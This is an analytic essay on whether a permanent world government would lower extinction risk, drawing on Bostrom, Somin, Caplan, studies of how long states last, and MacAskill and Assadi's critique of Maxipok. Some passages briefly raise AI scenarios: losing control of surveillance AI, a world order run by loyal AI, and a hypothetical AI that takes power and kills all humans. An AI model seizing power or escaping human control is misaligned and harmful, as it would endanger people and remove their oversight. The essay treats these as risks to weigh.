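Any state can go bad, but Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage. A state that stagnates or ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, and others may invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, new technology may filter in from abroad, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have none of these checks, because nobody would be outside it. A good one could recover some of the protection by keeping a variety of societies within its borders.

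Whether this makes extinction more likely depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that ten states each have an independent 10% chance per century of making a grave error, and that a singleton would also have a 10% chance. If the error kills only the people of the state that makes it, such as having no food stored when a volcanic winter comes, the chance that all ten states perish is one in ten billion, while the chance of extinction under a singleton is 10%. If one state's error is enough to kill everyone, the chance of extinction is about 65% with ten states and still 10% with a singleton.

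Engineered pandemics and hostile AI are mostly risks where one actor's failure could endanger everyone, which favours a singleton. Preparing to survive a disaster is different, because in a divided world, one country that took nuclear winter seriously might be enough to keep humanity going. A singleton that decided against preparing would make that decision for everyone.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports open borders and dislikes nationalism, opposes world government because people could not leave it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that emigrants choose a government more carefully than voters do. One vote almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy, and they would probably understand a world government even less well than their own. Someone who moves abroad gets the government they chose, and governments that want to keep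 workers and investment have to compete for them.

Somin grants that a federal constitution could preserve some of this diversity, and that a world government might open borders that are now closed. He doubts that federal limits would hold, since the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises. He also warns that a world democracy with a 1% chance per year of becoming a dictatorship would have a 37% chance of doing so within a century. The correct figure is 63%, since 37% is the chance that it stays democratic. After three centuries, it would have only a 5% chance of still being a democracy.

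None of the dangers Somin describes is itself extinction, but they affect the hazard rate indirectly, because governments discover their mistakes through elections, emigration and competition. He also thinks a few major powers could handle most global problems by agreement, as states did in 1987 when the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol is encouraging evidence for agreements on pollution, but weaker evidence for agreements on arms races, where each government would have to give up something it relies on for protection against the others.

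### Power without the motive

A more radical objection is that a global surveillance state would increase existential risk even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A government with the power to prevent a disaster may lack the motive to do so. Many governments fail to solve problems even within their own borders. For example, they subsidize farming and fossil fuels despite the harm, because the people who benefit are organized and the cost to each other person is small. A world state could spread such costs over billions of people, so small groups might exploit it even more easily.

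Such a state would also have to stay in power to protect anyone, and the two aims could conflict. It might keep nuclear weapons to use against regions that tried to break away. It would have to rely on AI to watch everyone, and losing control of a system with that much access could be catastrophic. It might pursue the most dangerous technologies itself, because new weapons would strengthen its rule. It might also suppress research that would protect people from those technologies, because inventions that made its subjects richer or more independent could threaten it.

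Critics point out that states have caused the worst man-made disasters so far. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, according to the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. These cases are strong evidence that a world state could commit atrocities on an enormous scale, but weaker evidence that it would cause human extinction, because regimes that commit mass murder usually want to keep ruling the survivors.

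The critics expect vaccines, protective equipment and other inventions to make surveillance unnecessary, but Bostrom's defenders reply that his argument concerns technologies that such defences would not stop in time. Even a defence that appeared on the same day as the weapon would have to work everywhere to stop an attack that might need to succeed only once, in one place. Defenders add that "effective" global governance, as Bostrom uses the phrase, may also mean governance that pursues the right aims. And monitoring could be narrow and last only until the most dangerous period was over, in which case the authority would not need to hold on to power at all costs.

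This last reply does not help the survival argument, which requires a permanent authority. The critics are also right on their main point, that nobody has yet designed a government with this much power that reliably serves the common interest.

The running example shows how much the singleton's motive matters. Suppose the singleton could cut the hazard rate from 1% to 0.01% per century, but there is only a 10% chance that it will. The chance that humanity survives 100,000 years then falls from 45% to 4.5%, which is worse than the 8% for a multipolar world with a 10% chance of becoming safe on its own. These figures barely change if a neglectful singleton is much more dangerous than the multipolar world instead of equally dangerous, because humanity would almost certainly die out within 100,000 years in either case. The extra danger would still matter greatly to people living in the next few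 centuries.

### What ended totalitarian regimes

In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He notes that Hitler's Reich fell in war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died.

Caplan concludes that how long such regimes last depends mainly on succession. The next generation of leaders must believe in the system, but isolating them from the outside world makes the state fall behind its rivals, and exposing them to it risks their losing faith. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals and its officials would have no freer society to envy. He therefore regards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves succession as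 the main technological one.

In a later post on Econlib, Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government. He admits that the number involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. Spread evenly over ten centuries, 5% is about 0.5% per century, which is compatible with 80,000 Hours' rough estimate of less than 1% for the next century.

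Research on dictators who die in office appears to contradict Caplan on succession. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in some other way. But Frantz and Kendall-Taylor report in Good Authority that the dictators who died in office had been in power for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for the others, so the regimes may already have been unusually strong. A year is also too short to test Caplan's claim. The Communist Party was still firmly in control a year after Stalin died, but how it ruled changed over time.

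Caplan and Somin both fear that a global tyranny would last longer than any before it. That durability is a good reason not to want one, but it supports the second premise of the survival argument, which requires the singleton to last. Anyone arguing that unity would not reduce extinction risk for long has to show that a world order would collapse even without outside enemies.

### How long states and empires have lasted

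Several researchers have measured the lifespans of states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied it to hundreds of premodern states. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied empires from the last five thousand years and compared his results with those in an earlier paper by Samuel Arbesman. For modern times, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, recorded how political regimes ended. They count a regime as over when the rules for choosing and keeping leaders change substantially, even if the country survives.

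| Study | Cases | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires | 3000 BC to AD 600 | Average life of about 220 years; the risk of collapse does not change with age |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | Last 5,000 years | Average life of 298 years, median of 210; the risk does not change with age |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states | 2000 BC to AD 1800 | The risk rises steeply for about two centuries, then levels off |
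| Djuve and colleagues | Over 1,900 regimes | 1789 to 2016 | Coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves are the most common endings |

With an average life of 298 years and a constant risk, an empire had about a 28% chance of ending in any given century. A singleton would need a risk per century about 4,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

The studies disagree about whether young states are safer than older ones, but none finds that states become safer as they age. Under MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, a regime uses each period of security to gain a longer one. If some past states had managed this, or had simply been much sturdier than the rest, the risk among the survivors should have fallen over time as the weaker ones disappeared. States also did not always decline visibly before they collapsed. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less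 than three centuries typically stayed at their greatest size until their collapse.

The figures depend a lot on what counts as an ending. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database behind the study by Scheffer and colleagues. The database's end dates can mark the collapse of a whole society, but also Rome's change from republic to empire or the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. Ciliberti likewise counts each Chinese dynasty separately but treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire. A reader of Caplan's first post suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years because it faced little outside pressure to change. Kemp's database divides Egypt into dynasties, so it would not appear there as one long-lived state.

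For a singleton, the relevant event is the end of world unity, and that unity could outlast many changes of ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz note in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of the regime changes since the Second World War that began or ended an autocracy replaced one autocracy with another. A coup in the world capital could do the same without dividing the world. None of the endings in these databases killed off humanity, so they are evidence about how long a singleton would last but provide almost none about its hazard rate during that time.

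### Would an automated order be different?

All of these states had neighbours and were run by humans. Ciliberti explains the constant risk partly by competition, in which an old empire is no safer than a young one because its rivals keep adapting too. A world order run by loyal AI would have no foreign enemies and no army that might stop obeying, so Finnveden and colleagues give the historical record little weight. It would also have no foreign examples to unsettle it. Japan had almost entirely given up guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

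New technology has often shifted power towards people with different values. For example, the printing press helped Protestantism spread. But Finnveden and colleagues think no invention would let a powerless group overcome an institution that already controlled nearly all the AI in the world.

This is a good answer to anyone who applies the 300-year average directly to a singleton. It deals best with invasions and coups, and less well with the other ending that Djuve and colleagues found most often, in which the rulers change the system themselves. AI officials who obey the rulers would help them do it. Officials would refuse only if they were loyal to a fixed constitution, which could make the order more brittle. According to the University of Exeter's account of research by Scheffer and colleagues, some past societies got through their crises and lasted much longer than average, but they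 had to reinvent themselves to do so.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest causes for the rising risk that don't require a foreign enemy, including environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity. Discontent among its subjects might not matter to an automated government, but the government would still depend on a complex system of its own, which Hanson warns could decay.

AI could also shorten the life of a world order. Finnveden and colleagues point out that machines think much faster than people, so wars and shifts of power could come much faster too. If political events sped up a hundredfold, an order as fragile as a historical empire would last about three years. They take this as a reason for rulers to invest in stability early, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the first attempts would succeed.

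The historical data therefore cannot rule out a singleton that lasts a million years, though they include no example of one. They are a sensible starting point for estimating how long a singleton would last if it had the ordinary weaknesses of governments.

### If the singleton lasts three centuries

Suppose that a singleton removes all risk of extinction for L centuries and then breaks up, after which the old hazard rate h returns. At any later date T, humanity's chance of survival is

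`(1 − q)(1 − h)^(T − L)`

Without the singleton, the chance would be (1 − h)^T. The attempt improves the odds only if

`q < 1 − (1 − h)^L`

The right-hand side is the risk of extinction that the multipolar world would have faced during the L centuries. With h at 1% and L at 3, it is 2.97%. A singleton that lasts as long as an average empire therefore avoids a risk of about 3%, and any transition risk above that cancels the gain. If the singleton's lifespan is uncertain but averages three centuries, with a constant risk of ending, the threshold is still about 3%.

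This table gives the highest transition risk worth taking for the sake of survival after the break-up.

| Multipolar hazard rate per century | Singleton lasts 1 century | 3 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| One in six | 17% | 42% | 84% |

In the running example, with its 50% transition risk, the singleton would have to last about 7,000 years. If both worlds kept their hazard rates indefinitely, a follower of the survival argument could accept a 99% transition risk. The case for taking such risks therefore depends mostly on assuming that the singleton is permanent.

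The break-up could be dangerous too. The successor states might fight over the singleton's weapons, and they would have no experience of living with rivals. If the break-up carried a 2% risk of extinction, the transition to a singleton would have to carry a risk below about 1% for the singleton to improve humanity's chance of survival. Trying again afterwards would not help if every attempt carried the same risks, since each new singleton would also have to prevent more risk than it added.

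Even the 3% may be too high. Suppose the multipolar world would become safe after ten centuries of developing better defences and institutions. A singleton that froze this development for three centuries and then collapsed would leave humanity still facing the same ten dangerous centuries. It would help only if this development continued under its rule, and a government that feared change might well stop it.

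Even a small chance that a singleton would be permanent considerably raises the transition risk worth taking. Suppose the multipolar world has a 10% chance of becoming safe after ten centuries, whether those centuries come before or after a failed singleton. Suppose also that the singleton either lasts forever with a hazard rate of 0.01% or collapses after three centuries in which nothing improves. If the goal is to survive for 100,000 years, a 1% chance of permanence justifies a transition risk of up to about 9%, and a 10% chance justifies up to about 50%. But the record of past empires does not support even a 1% chance. If empires last three centuries on average and face a constant risk of collapse, about 3% would last a thousand years, which fits the data well, and practically none would last ten thousand. Any confidence in permanence therefore has to rest on the argument that AI makes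 a new kind of institution possible.

### What could go wrong in the transition

War is the most obvious danger. A state that tried to unite the world by force would have to defeat or intimidate every other great power, including those with nuclear weapons. The attempt could start a war between great powers, which Jebari and Adler think could threaten extinction. As an illustration, if half of all such attempts led to an all-out nuclear war with a 5% chance of killing everyone, the transition would carry a 2.5% risk of extinction from war alone. That risk would cancel nearly all of the benefit of a singleton that lasted three centuries.

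A government that expected a rival to gain permanent control of the world might attack while it still could, even if the rival had no such plan. If advanced AI were the route to power, fear of coming second would also encourage each side to neglect safety, and the winner might lose control of its own AI.

80,000 Hours suggests that a state with far better AI could threaten its rivals into handing over critical systems without fighting. This would lower the transition risk if the rivals believed the threat and couldn't retaliate. A state that was only slightly ahead, or wrongly thought it was far ahead, would be in the most dangerous position because its rivals could still do enormous damage.

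Attempts to establish a singleton can also fail. 80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who tried to entrench permanent rule would have a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A failed attempt risks war and leaves the world divided. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, and success brought three safe centuries, an attempt would improve humanity's chance of survival only if its own risk of causing extinction were below about 0.15%. If success were certain, that limit would be 3%.

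The transition risk q should include only the danger that the attempt to form a singleton adds. Great powers might go to war anyway, and the multipolar world's hazard rate h already includes that risk. Bostrom thinks a catastrophic war could persuade people to accept a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. That war would also count toward h, unless somebody had started it to unite the world.

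Unification by consent would be much safer. Bostrom suggests that support for it could grow gradually if problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing. Finnveden and colleagues add that agreements enforced by AI could help rival powers trust one another's promises. But at some point every state would have to give up the weapons that allow it to leave. Until then the union would not be a singleton, and the members that disarmed first would be defenseless against the rest.

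## What different decision rules make of the arithmetic

Even if every power could disarm safely and join a world government by consent, people would still have to decide how much to give up for survival. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi isolate this question with a bioweapons case they call Strong World Government, in which forming the government carries no risk of its own. Followers of Max-PS and Maxipok would accept a permanent 5% loss of value to end a 1% risk of extinction this century, but someone who maximizes expected value would refuse.

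### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the decision-maker leaves things as they are. The action changes expected value by

`(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)`

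They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

In Strong World Government, the baseline world without the government has a 0.99 chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the value of its future can be set at 1. With the government, the chance rises to 1 and the value falls to 0.95. The existential impact is therefore 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, because expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. A follower of Maxipok would still favor the government, since they consider only the existential impact.

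In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. The government lowers the curve by 5% everywhere and makes it less likely to stop this century. Someone who maximizes expected value compares areas, so a longer curve can make up for a lower one. A follower of Max-PS considers only whether the curve continues. The forum post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* makes a related point about the curve's height. It could be anywhere between 100% and −100% of the best possible, so a focus on "drastic" changes leaves out many of the ways the future could become better or worse.

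### When the danger comes back every century

MacAskill and Assadi give the risk for this century only. Suppose that terrorists could try again in every later century, so that without the government the risk stays at 1% per century. Suppose also that, with or without the government, humanity faces a further 0.01% risk per century from natural causes.

On the Simple Model, the future without the government is then worth about 98 centuries at their normal value. With the government, civilization can expect to last 9,999 centuries at 95% of that value, which is worth about 9,499 normal centuries, or about 97 times as much.

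MacAskill and Assadi's formula uses a single probability of catastrophe, which does not suit a recurring danger because both worlds end eventually. The same split works, however, when applied to each century and summed. The table shows the totals for both versions of the case, including natural risk in each. The unit is one century at its normal value.

| | Danger lasts one century | Danger recurs every century |
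|---|---|---|
| Future without the government | 9,899 | 98 |
| Future with the government | 9,499 | 9,499 |
| Existential impact | +100 | +9,901 |
| Trajectory impact | −500 | −500 |
| Overall change | −400 | +9,401 |

The government's future and the harm it does to the quality of life are the same in both columns. Only the future without the government differs. In the one-off version, a world that refuses the government and survives the century is safe from bioterrorism afterwards and can expect nearly ten thousand more good centuries. In the recurring version, it can expect about a hundred.

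Even a temporary danger can change the verdict. In the next table, the 1% risk eventually disappears on its own. The figures are shares of the value the future would have with neither the bioweapons nor the government. A world with the government keeps 95% of that value in every row.

| How long the 1% risk lasts | Value without the government | Better on expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 99% | Refusing |
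| 5 centuries | 95.1% | Refusing, barely |
| 6 centuries | 94.1% | The government |
| 10 centuries | 90.4% | The government |
| 100 centuries | 37% | The government |
| Forever | 1% | The government |

Strong World Government is therefore a counterexample to Maxipok only if the danger passes within about five centuries. Maxipok and expected value conflict less the longer the danger lasts. If the risk recurs forever, the break-even quality falls from 99% to about 1%, and following either rule leads to the same choice about any government that is only somewhat worse.

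The example also depends on how long the harm lasts. If the 5% loss faded, the government could be worth having even against a one-off danger. With a natural risk of 0.01% per century, the loss would have to continue for more than 220,000 years before it outweighed the 1% risk of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi's case combines a brief danger with an almost permanent loss. This combination is possible but strange, because a danger that lasts a century calls only for a government that lasts a century. A temporary government that made the century 5% worse would lose a twentieth of a century's value and gain about a hundred centuries. Followers of all three rules would welcome it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties include clauses requiring states to reauthorize them, so that decisions do not become permanent by default.

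The split between existential and trajectory impact depends partly on an accounting choice. MacAskill and Assadi's formula values additional survival at the baseline's quality, then counts the loss of quality across the whole longer future. One could instead value the extra centuries at the government's lower quality. In the recurring case, the trajectory impact would then be about −5 centuries instead of −500, and the existential impact would be smaller by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. The two methods give almost the same split when effects are small, but when an action greatly extends the future, there is no single correct figure for the loss of quality that a follower of Maxipok ignores.

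### What Max-PS permits

Under Max-PS, quality can at most break ties, and exact ties between two world orders would be very rare. If a permanent dictatorship had even a one-in-a-million better chance of surviving than a free world, someone following the rule would choose the dictatorship.

The survivors need not be human, because MacAskill and Assadi count a civilization of AI systems as human-originating. Suppose that handing all power to AI would cut the chance that civilization ends this century from 1% to 0.5%, but that the AI would certainly kill every human. A follower of Max-PS would hand over power. MacAskill and Assadi note that, in practice, the rule therefore gives no reason to work on AI alignment, the highest priority on Ord's list in *The Precipice*.

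Greaves sets a stricter condition for replacing humanity without catastrophe. Successors that lack humans' morally important capacities must at least go on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. A civilization of machines that felt nothing and never created beings that could feel would not meet this condition, though it would satisfy Max-PS if it still counted as a civilization.

MacAskill and Assadi construct this rule, which they do not hold, to show what would follow from "persistence skepticism", the view that only extinction has permanent effects. On this view, the effects of world wars, global dictatorships and great changes in values all fade eventually, as most of the effects of ancient Egypt's politics have. Preventing extinction would then be the only way to improve the distant future. People sometimes use this argument to defend Maxipok, but it supports only the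 narrower rule, because the effects of a lasting tyranny would fade too.

MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They think it could come from institutions enforced by AGI or from the division of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, since attackers would have to reach and hit precise targets light years away. Defenders could also surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever first settled a system might therefore keep it indefinitely.

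Persistence skepticism is an especially bad reason for accepting a stable singleton. If nothing except extinction has lasting effects, the singleton will not last either, and the old hazard rate will return. If it does last, at least one political arrangement can persist for millions of years, and its quality matters for all that time. The singleton's values might change while its authority survived, so that bad values at the start did no permanent harm. But this would have to be true of the particular singleton proposed, and a regime designed to preserve its founders' values would be the least likely to change in this way.

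### Where Maxipok draws the line

Followers of Maxipok want more than survival, so they would reject a lock-in bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. How much protection this gives depends on how the term is defined. One definition that Greaves considers includes any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes a catastrophe that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. A world government that preserved 40% of the future's value would probably be a catastrophe under the first definition but probably not under the second.

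With any such threshold for an acceptable outcome, a small difference in value can reverse the decision. Suppose the threshold is half the value. In the one-off case, a follower of Maxipok would accept a government that preserved 51% of the value, although expected value would drop from 0.99 to 0.51. The same person would refuse one that preserved 49%, because the chance of an acceptable outcome would fall from 99% to zero.

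In practice, nobody would know beforehand whether a government would become a lasting tyranny. Greaves points out that even shortly after a totalitarian takeover, an observer could not be certain that it was permanent. A follower of Maxipok therefore has to weigh the chance that the government becomes such a tyranny against the chance of extinction without it. If the extinction risk is a one-off 1%, they would reject the government whenever the chance of lasting tyranny is above 1%. Somin's hypothetical world democracy, which has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, would fail this test in its second year if the dictatorship was permanent and terrible.

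The test is much easier to pass when the danger recurs. Suppose an outcome is acceptable if civilization lasts 100,000 years without falling under such a tyranny. The multipolar world has a 0.004% chance of lasting that long, and the world under the government has a 90% chance. Even if the government were 90% likely to become a terrible tyranny, its chance of an acceptable outcome would still be 9%. Maxipok therefore rarely rules out a dangerous singleton when the alternative is almost certain extinction.

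Maxipok can also be stricter than expected value. Suppose a singleton is certain to preserve only 5% of the future's value, while a multipolar world has a 1% chance of becoming safe after ten centuries. The singleton's future is worth about 500 normal centuries and the multipolar world's about 190. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore choose the singleton. A follower of Maxipok would reject it, because they would see no chance of an acceptable outcome with the singleton and about a 0.9% chance without it.

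This last contrast depends on treating the loss of 95% of the value as a catastrophe whatever the alternative was. Greaves tentatively prefers a definition based on loss of expected value. If creating the singleton raises expected value because the world was otherwise heading for extinction, its creation could hardly count as a catastrophe in that sense. Maxipok would then no longer rule out the singleton because of its poor quality of life, and the rule would move closer to ordinary expected value. Anyone who wants Maxipok to exclude permanent tyranny needs a definition of catastrophe that compares the outcome with what humanity could have achieved, even if humanity probably would not have achieved it.

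### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok comes from an argument about speed. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that every year's delay in settling the universe loses an enormous number of good lives, but that utilitarians should care most about the probability that settlement happens at all. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of a million years would lose only 0.1% of it, the same expected loss as a 0.1% risk of extinction. That is a good reason to put safety ahead of speed, but it doesn't directly address quality. A permanent 5% loss of quality would be as bad as a delay of 50 million years.

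MacAskill and Assadi think a defender of Maxipok needs an assumption they call Dichotomy to extend the argument to quality. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other having some very high value, with little in between, and nothing we can do today would move the future outside them. If differences within each cluster are also small, we can make a large difference only by moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

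Dichotomy seems to fail if we imagine a permanent dictator, who could create a wonderful society, a terrible one, or anything in between, depending on what they wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously.

The best-known argument is Bostrom's suggestion that many civilizations that are good enough will approach the best possible course over time. A society that had achieved 1% of what was possible might be almost certain to reach 90%. On this view, the world government's 5% loss would not be permanent, because its citizens or rulers would eventually correct it.

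MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of a change of heart. They also consider the argument that people's selfish wants may become easy to satisfy as they get richer, while their wish to do good does not. On this argument, even slightly altruistic people with astronomical resources would spend most of them on others. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as possible. And people with sincere moral aims can be wrong about morality, and spend a galaxy's resources on endless temples to their god.

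One reader of the paper offered a subtler argument for convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, and who share all their evidence, should reach similar views about what is right. Their futures would then resemble one another even if those views were mistaken. This may well be true of people who keep arguing, but it does not apply to a singleton that has settled its values and no longer considers new arguments.

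Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people at any time, living in peace, with nature largely restored. Most people would not give up this future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however good it was. If value has an upper limit and a future like this is close to it, most surviving civilizations will end up with nearly the same value.

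Such a ceiling could reverse the conclusion about Strong World Government. Suppose a civilization reaches 63% of the greatest possible value after a hundred normal centuries and more than 99% after five hundred. In the one-off case, with the natural risk included, the expected value is 98% of the maximum without the government and 99% with it. The 5% loss hardly matters, because a long future gets close to the ceiling anyway, while extinction this century would lose everything. In the recurring case, the expected value is still higher with the government, but the ratio is 2 to 1 instead of 97 to 1.

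MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the ceiling is in the right place. It has to be low enough for most futures to get near it, but high enough that humanity is not near it already. If the total includes the happiness of past societies and distant aliens, the value of an action today depends on how well their lives went, which seems absurd. The total may also be so large that anything humanity does changes it only a tiny amount, and a curve is almost straight over such small changes. Someone with a bounded view would then rank options much as an ordinary maximizer of expected value does, and would again refuse the government. Badness also seems to have no corresponding limit, so the worst futures would not cluster near zero.

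The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best possible use "valorium". A civilization that did anything else would achieve almost nothing compared with one devoted to producing valorium. They find some evidence for this in human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, which suggests that pleasure does not have such extremes. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since we can't infer much from either kind of evidence about beings very different from humans.

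They then offer two objections that apply to Dichotomy however one defends it. One is that many groups with different values might share the future's resources. If a third of the resources went to groups that produced valorium, the future would have about a third of the greatest possible value, and a small shift in the shares would change its value only slightly. A commenter answered that if there were vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, so most futures would be about equally good and surviving until the resources were shared out would matter most. The objection is also weaker for a singleton than for a multipolar world, because a singleton could impose one set of values on everyone, so Dichotomy is most plausible if we accept a singleton, which is the choice in question.

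MacAskill and Assadi also object that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who gives some weight to both Dichotomy and a smooth range of outcomes should expect a mixture, which is not dichotomous. This would not follow if the best futures were far better on the theories that imply Dichotomy, because those theories would then dominate the average. But philosophers disagree about how to compare value between moral theories. If the theory with the higher stakes always counts for more, a more extreme theory can always replace it, so this reasoning never yields an answer.

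### A rule of thumb or a principle

Bostrom himself calls Maxipok at best a rule of thumb in his 2013 paper on existential risk, and he restricts it to actions people take out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. In a reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead the same year, he wrote that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if many plausible futures vary continuously in quality. He named global values and coordination as things that might vary in this way and affect the value of the distant future accordingly. A world government would change both. Bostrom also warned against retreating to ever safer principles, because that ends in "do what is best", which is certainly correct but gives no guidance.

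MacAskill and Assadi turn the rule of thumb into a precise claim. In the decisions with the highest stakes for the distant future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. In Strong World Government, refusing is the best option overall but has no existential impact, while forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01. If even one of the highest-stakes decisions has this structure, the precise claim is false.

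A commenter on the paper objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, and should be judged by how often it gives good ones compared with other rules people might adopt. The commenter, too, had argued against a stronger claim, that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should make Maxipok their guiding principle, and thought Bostrom's writing supports this claim in some ways. But the commenter doubted that Bostrom would have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, or the strong form of Dichotomy needed to defend it. The commenter also wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, as well as proof that some exist. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The commenter thought they had not shown that people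 who pursued these would do better than people who followed Maxipok.

Another reader thought an advantage of Maxipok was that rivals could agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. This advantage helps more with arms control than with a singleton, because the three powers would have to agree on who governs a singleton whatever their reasons for forming it.

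The objection that maxipok is only a rule of thumb is fair to Bostrom, but it does not save the survival argument. Maxipok works well in ordinary cases because most ways of preventing catastrophe do not make the surviving future much worse. It is a poor guide to whether to accept permanent rule under inferior values, because that choice sets survival against the quality of the future.

The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy that may be easier to believe. On this view, most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves, and losses of around 5% would be rare. The view allows exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that wastes the other half.

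This version defends Maxipok well, because it implies that cases like Strong World Government are rare. But it also makes the rule much less favourable to singletons. If permanent authoritarian control would probably destroy more than 90% of the future's value, a follower of Maxipok should refuse the government in the original case, because the risk of that loss is far greater than the 1% risk of extinction.

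## Surviving under worse values

A permanent world order could be worse than the multipolar world in three ways. Life under it could be less good but still well worth having, nearly worthless, or worse than nothing. A low risk of extinction counts in the singleton's favour in the first two cases and against it in the third.

### Less good, nearly worthless, or worse than nothing

Extinction has a value of zero, which divides centuries that are better than nothing from those that are worse. A century is worse than nothing if, counting everyone who lives in it, it would be better for it never to happen. This can be true even if some of its people have good lives, provided enough others suffer badly.

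The table gives the expected value of trying to create the singleton in the running example, with its 50% transition risk, at three hazard rates. The unit is one century of the multipolar world at its normal value, v. The multipolar world's future is worth 99 units because its hazard rate is 1%.

| Value of a century under the singleton | Hazard rate 0.1% | Hazard rate 0.01% | Hazard rate 0.001% |
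|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good (0.5v) | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Nearly worthless (0.001v) | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Worse than nothing (−0.1v) | −50 | −500 | −5,000 |

A singleton that is half as good is worth having at all three rates. The nearly worthless one is not, but it would be if its hazard rate fell below about one in 200,000 per century, because enough centuries of almost no value add up to more than 99 good ones. Many people find this hard to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined choosing between a century of ecstasy and an eternity of muzak and potatoes, with every day barely worth living. He thought the century would be better, however long the other life lasted. Someone who agrees, and thinks the same about civilizations, must reject the Simple Model's method of adding up value across centuries, and can refuse a nearly worthless singleton no matter how safe it is.

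In the bottom row, each tenfold cut in the hazard rate makes the outcome ten times worse. Every method of protecting an order from disaster, rebellion and drift would then prolong the harm. If a harmful order already existed and nobody could reform it, a higher risk of extinction would improve its expected value.

Nobody would know in advance which row they were choosing. Suppose a singleton has a 90% chance of producing centuries worth 0.1v and a 10% chance of producing centuries worth −v. The expected value of each century is

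`0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × (−v) = −0.01v`

A singleton with a hazard rate of 0.01% lasts 9,999 centuries on average, so that comes to about −100v, or −50v after accounting for the transition risk. The multipolar world is worth +99v. A survival-first rule still ranks the singleton higher because it is far more likely to last 100,000 years. The ranking would be the same if every century under the singleton were certain to be worth −v.

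Expected value favours this singleton only if the chance of the terrible outcome is below about 7%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a few percentage points. The result also depends on which orders last longest. If the terrible ones typically survived only a tenth as long as the tolerable ones, the total would be about +400v instead of −50v, which would make the gamble a good one.

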